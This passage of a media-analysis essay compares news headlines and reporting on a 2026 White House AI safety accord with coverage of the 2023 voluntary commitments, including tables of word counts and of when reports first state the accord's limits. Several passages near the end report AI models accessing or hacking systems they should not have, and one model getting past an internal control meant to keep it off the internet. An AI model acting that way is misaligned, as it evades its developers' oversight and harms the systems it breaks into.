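On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Three months later the administration still hadn't published the framework for these reviews. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework and objected to a "confidential process". In July 2023, reporters could read the full text of the commitments on the day they were announced.

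The second scheme more closely resembles the 2023 commitments. On 29 September, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee receive all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

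Trump told reporters he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days after the signing, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would lead a new group that included the vice president and the treasury secretary. On 3 December Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

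The accord therefore had an outside auditor and, eventually, some dates, both of which critics had found lacking in the 2023 commitments. It was weaker on openness, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas in 2023 the companies had promised public reports on major new models.

### Fourteen headlines

The sample for September 2026 has 14 headlines from the first news reports of the accord. It includes headlines from the Associated Press, Reuters, Axios and CBS, but none from The New York Times or The Washington Post. It leaves out aggregators' summaries and headlines that don't refer to the accord, such as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). If a headline covers several events, only the part about the accord counts.

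| | July 2023 (29 headlines) | September 2026 (14 headlines) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies act alone | 24 | 5 |
| President or White House acts alone | 2 | 2 |
| Both act | 3 | 6 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 1 |
| Most common verb | Agree (9) | Sign (6) |
| "Voluntary" or "voluntarily" | 5 | 6 |
| "Safeguards" | 11 | 0 |
| A stated weakness | 1 | 0 |

The share of headlines with "voluntary" rose from 17% to 43%. Trade sites don't explain the rise, since two of the five trade headlines have the word, about the same proportion as in the rest of the sample. But the samples are small. If both had been random and editors' habits hadn't changed, chance would produce a rise this large about 8% of the time.

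Six news outlets used the word "voluntary" in their headlines about the 2026 pledges. Axios ran *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), and Singapore's The Straits Times ran a Reuters report as *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). CBS News published *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, and the trade site SiliconANGLE published *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). TechSpot's headline was *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, and India's Free Press Journal ran Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

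Comparing the same news organisations in both years is fairer than comparing the totals, and it shows a modest increase in the use of "voluntary" in headlines. CBS used the word in both years, and the Associated Press used it in neither. Axios and Reuters left it out in July 2023, but each used it in one of their two headlines in 2026.

Most editors left "voluntary" out of their headlines in 2023, even though the White House had put it at the top of its fact sheet. The word's use in 2026 headlines is more telling because it isn't in the accord's title, so editors had to add it themselves.

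Four more headlines conveyed something similar in Trump's words. The Associated Press ran *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), and NPR (2026) used the same headline. Tom's Hardware also used "self-police" in *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. IAPP used "morally binding" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The Jerusalem Post, which ran an earlier version of the Reuters report as *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, also used "morally binding" in the headline above the text.

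"Self-police" was more informative than "safeguards" had been in 2023, because it made clear that the companies would be watching themselves. But Trump meant it as praise, so its appearance doesn't show that the editors were sceptical. "Morally binding" is harder to interpret. A lawyer will understand that it doesn't mean legally binding, but someone scrolling past may notice only "binding". CBS avoided the problem by putting "voluntary" right after the phrase.

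The government had a larger role in the headlines because Trump signed the accord next to the executives, while Biden had only announced the companies' promises. "Sign" was also a more accurate verb than "agree".

Eight of the 14 headlines contain "accord", a word editors took from the White House, and only Axios put it in quotation marks. Four contain "super intelligence" or its abbreviation, including Fox Business's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Mascellino and Compton, 2026). Many people in AI use that term for machines far more capable than humans, so a reader could have thought the companies were making rules for something that didn't exist yet. Two weeks later, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) still felt the need to explain that the term here meant AI in general.

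### How soon the reports reached the limits

The next table defines a limit the same way as for July 2023, so neither the word "voluntary" nor the president's own remarks count as one. Each Axios bullet point counts as a paragraph. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is Axios' longer account from the following morning.

| Report | First limit, by paragraph | Critics |
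|---|---|---|
| IAPP, by Duball | 4: no enforcement mechanism | 1 |
| Axios, by Basu | 6: "deliberately light-touch" | 0 |
| SiliconANGLE, by Deutscher | 6: existing guardrails sometimes fail | 0 |
| Infosecurity Magazine, by Mascellino | 12: no new regulatory requirements | 0 |
| Associated Press, by Rugaber and colleagues | 14: an expert doubts self-policing | 2 |
| Reuters, via The Straits Times | None | 0 |

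In July 2023 the Associated Press mentioned a limit of the commitments in its second paragraph, and Reuters did so in its 16th. Both did worse in 2026. This is partly excusable for the Associated Press, because its early caveat in 2023 was that nobody had named an auditor, and the 2026 accord does provide for auditors. But its 2026 report never states outright that no one can penalise a company for ignoring the accord. Readers had to infer that from "voluntary" in the first paragraph and "morally binding" in the eleventh.

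Reporters also could no longer rely on the president for a note of caution. In 2023 they could quote Biden, who wanted new laws, but Trump promised on the day of the 2026 accord never to "stifle" the technology. Warnings had to come from others, including a signatory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was "still under discussion". Basu contrasted Amodei's description of the accord as only "a start" with the satisfaction of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

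The later Reuters version has no caveat about the accord itself, but it includes many details that could support a reader's suspicions. It reports a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, had given $25 million with his wife to a political committee aligned with Trump.

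The later version of the report is also clearer. In The Jerusalem Post's version, the first sentence said that executives "agreed to establish standards". The later version calls those standards "voluntary" and omits the phrase "morally binding" from the text. Reuters or the Singaporean editors might have made the change.

As in 2023, one critic was widely quoted. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the dangers. Duball used the same quotation and credited it to NPR. The Associated Press had introduced Pascal as an example of people who found the accord's wording vague, but in the quotation he objects to any voluntary pledge, however precisely worded.

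The harshest comment came from Newsweek. According to *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), the magazine argued that AI cannot conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with corporate boardrooms. The first point is irrelevant because the accord is supposed to bind companies and their staff. The second repeats James Steyer's 2023 complaint in stronger language.

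Deutscher made a better argument in two sentences. The accord asks companies for controls that stop their models from attacking other systems, which the leading companies already had. Yet OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. If a control has already failed, a promise to have controls gives little assurance unless somebody tests them, so the quality of the auditors is the most important detail. None of the six reports explained who would qualify as an auditor or how much a company would have to show them.

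### Promise or recommendation

Reporters disagreed about what the six companies had done by signing. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the companies "would implement" controls, which is a promise. The early Reuters version said the document "asks", "urges" and "requests", and Deutscher wrote of recommendations. Mascellino reported that companies "should" establish the four layers but then used "requires" for two of them, much as Reuters had in September 2023.

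The difference between a promise and advice matters to anyone who later wants to accuse a company of breaking its word. Mascellino handled this best, reporting that the signatories had committed to the measures whether or not they became law. The December deadlines also make more sense as terms of a promise than as advice. Reuters' headline about them, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, instead made the deadline sound like an order, although the companies had agreed to it.

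The accord says companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways". Duball misquoted this as "in intended ways", which reverses the meaning.

### Who remembered 2023

None of the five reports by the Associated Press, Reuters, Basu, Mascellino and Deutscher mentions the 2023 commitments, so their readers would not have learned that a president had announced something similar before. The sample is small, and another writer may well have made the comparison, but it includes both of the big agencies whose stories other outlets reprint.

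The Associated Press came closest to mentioning the 2023 commitments. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had "previously committed to doing" so. They didn't specify when or to whom, so the phrase could refer to the 2023 White House pledge, the Seoul promises of 2024 or the companies' own policies. A list of suggested reading below Mascellino's article includes a July 2023 story about the founding of the Frontier Model Forum, but Mascellino doesn't explain the connection.

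So these reporters didn't treat the earlier pledge as a precedent or as a failure. Basu called only the new accord "light-touch", though the term would have suited the 2023 text well.

The omission deprived readers of some useful facts. Five of the six companies, all except xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026. An earlier Associated Press version, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026), reported that Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the White House lunch. The final version dropped both names, which removed the obvious question of why two large companies had attended the lunch but not joined the accord.

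Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges require a public report, but none of the five news reports asked whether anyone outside the companies would see the audits.

Trump had little reason to remind reporters of the 2023 commitments. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the June order, credited him with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Adding that he was now using voluntary commitments, the mildest of those policies, would have been awkward. Reporters may have followed the White House in leaving this out, as they had often followed its omissions in July 2023.

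### What else had changed

It would be a mistake to attribute the differences in coverage to lessons from 2023, because almost everything around the announcement was different.

Reporters covering the 2026 pledges could cite actual harms, whereas their example of danger when the first companies signed in 2023 was a fake photograph of the Pentagon. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of their models accessing systems they shouldn't have, and Basu presented the accord as Washington's answer to the worst run of safety failures so far. He noted that the New York Times had reported the same day that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models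 improved. After these incidents, "self-police" sounds worse than it would have in 2023, even when a reporter only quotes it.

The political positions had also reversed since 2023, when the White House asked for laws and the companies offered promises in the meantime. Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described executives asking for rules that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to write. On the eve of the visit, Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected the executives to be "fêted" rather than reprimanded. Roll Call used the same verb in its headline afterwards, and reported in the subheading that House Speaker Mike Johnson had promised "steady hands" but no legislation. This coverage criticized the government's inaction, a criticism that Biden's announcement had largely escaped.

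Reporters also covered the accord alongside other news. The Reuters report is partly about data centres, which many communities opposed and which worried Republicans before the November elections, and Compton's headline put the renaming of AI first. By 2 October the accord was a secondary item in The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), while Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, covered how the industry was preparing for a Democratic Congress. These other topics left less room for the accord's terms, which may be why the Associated Press got to the doubts so late.

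The conservative site Townhall ran the warmest headline, *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (Bolt, 2026), probably out of party loyalty. The Biden White House had also used the word "secured" for its own commitments in July 2023.
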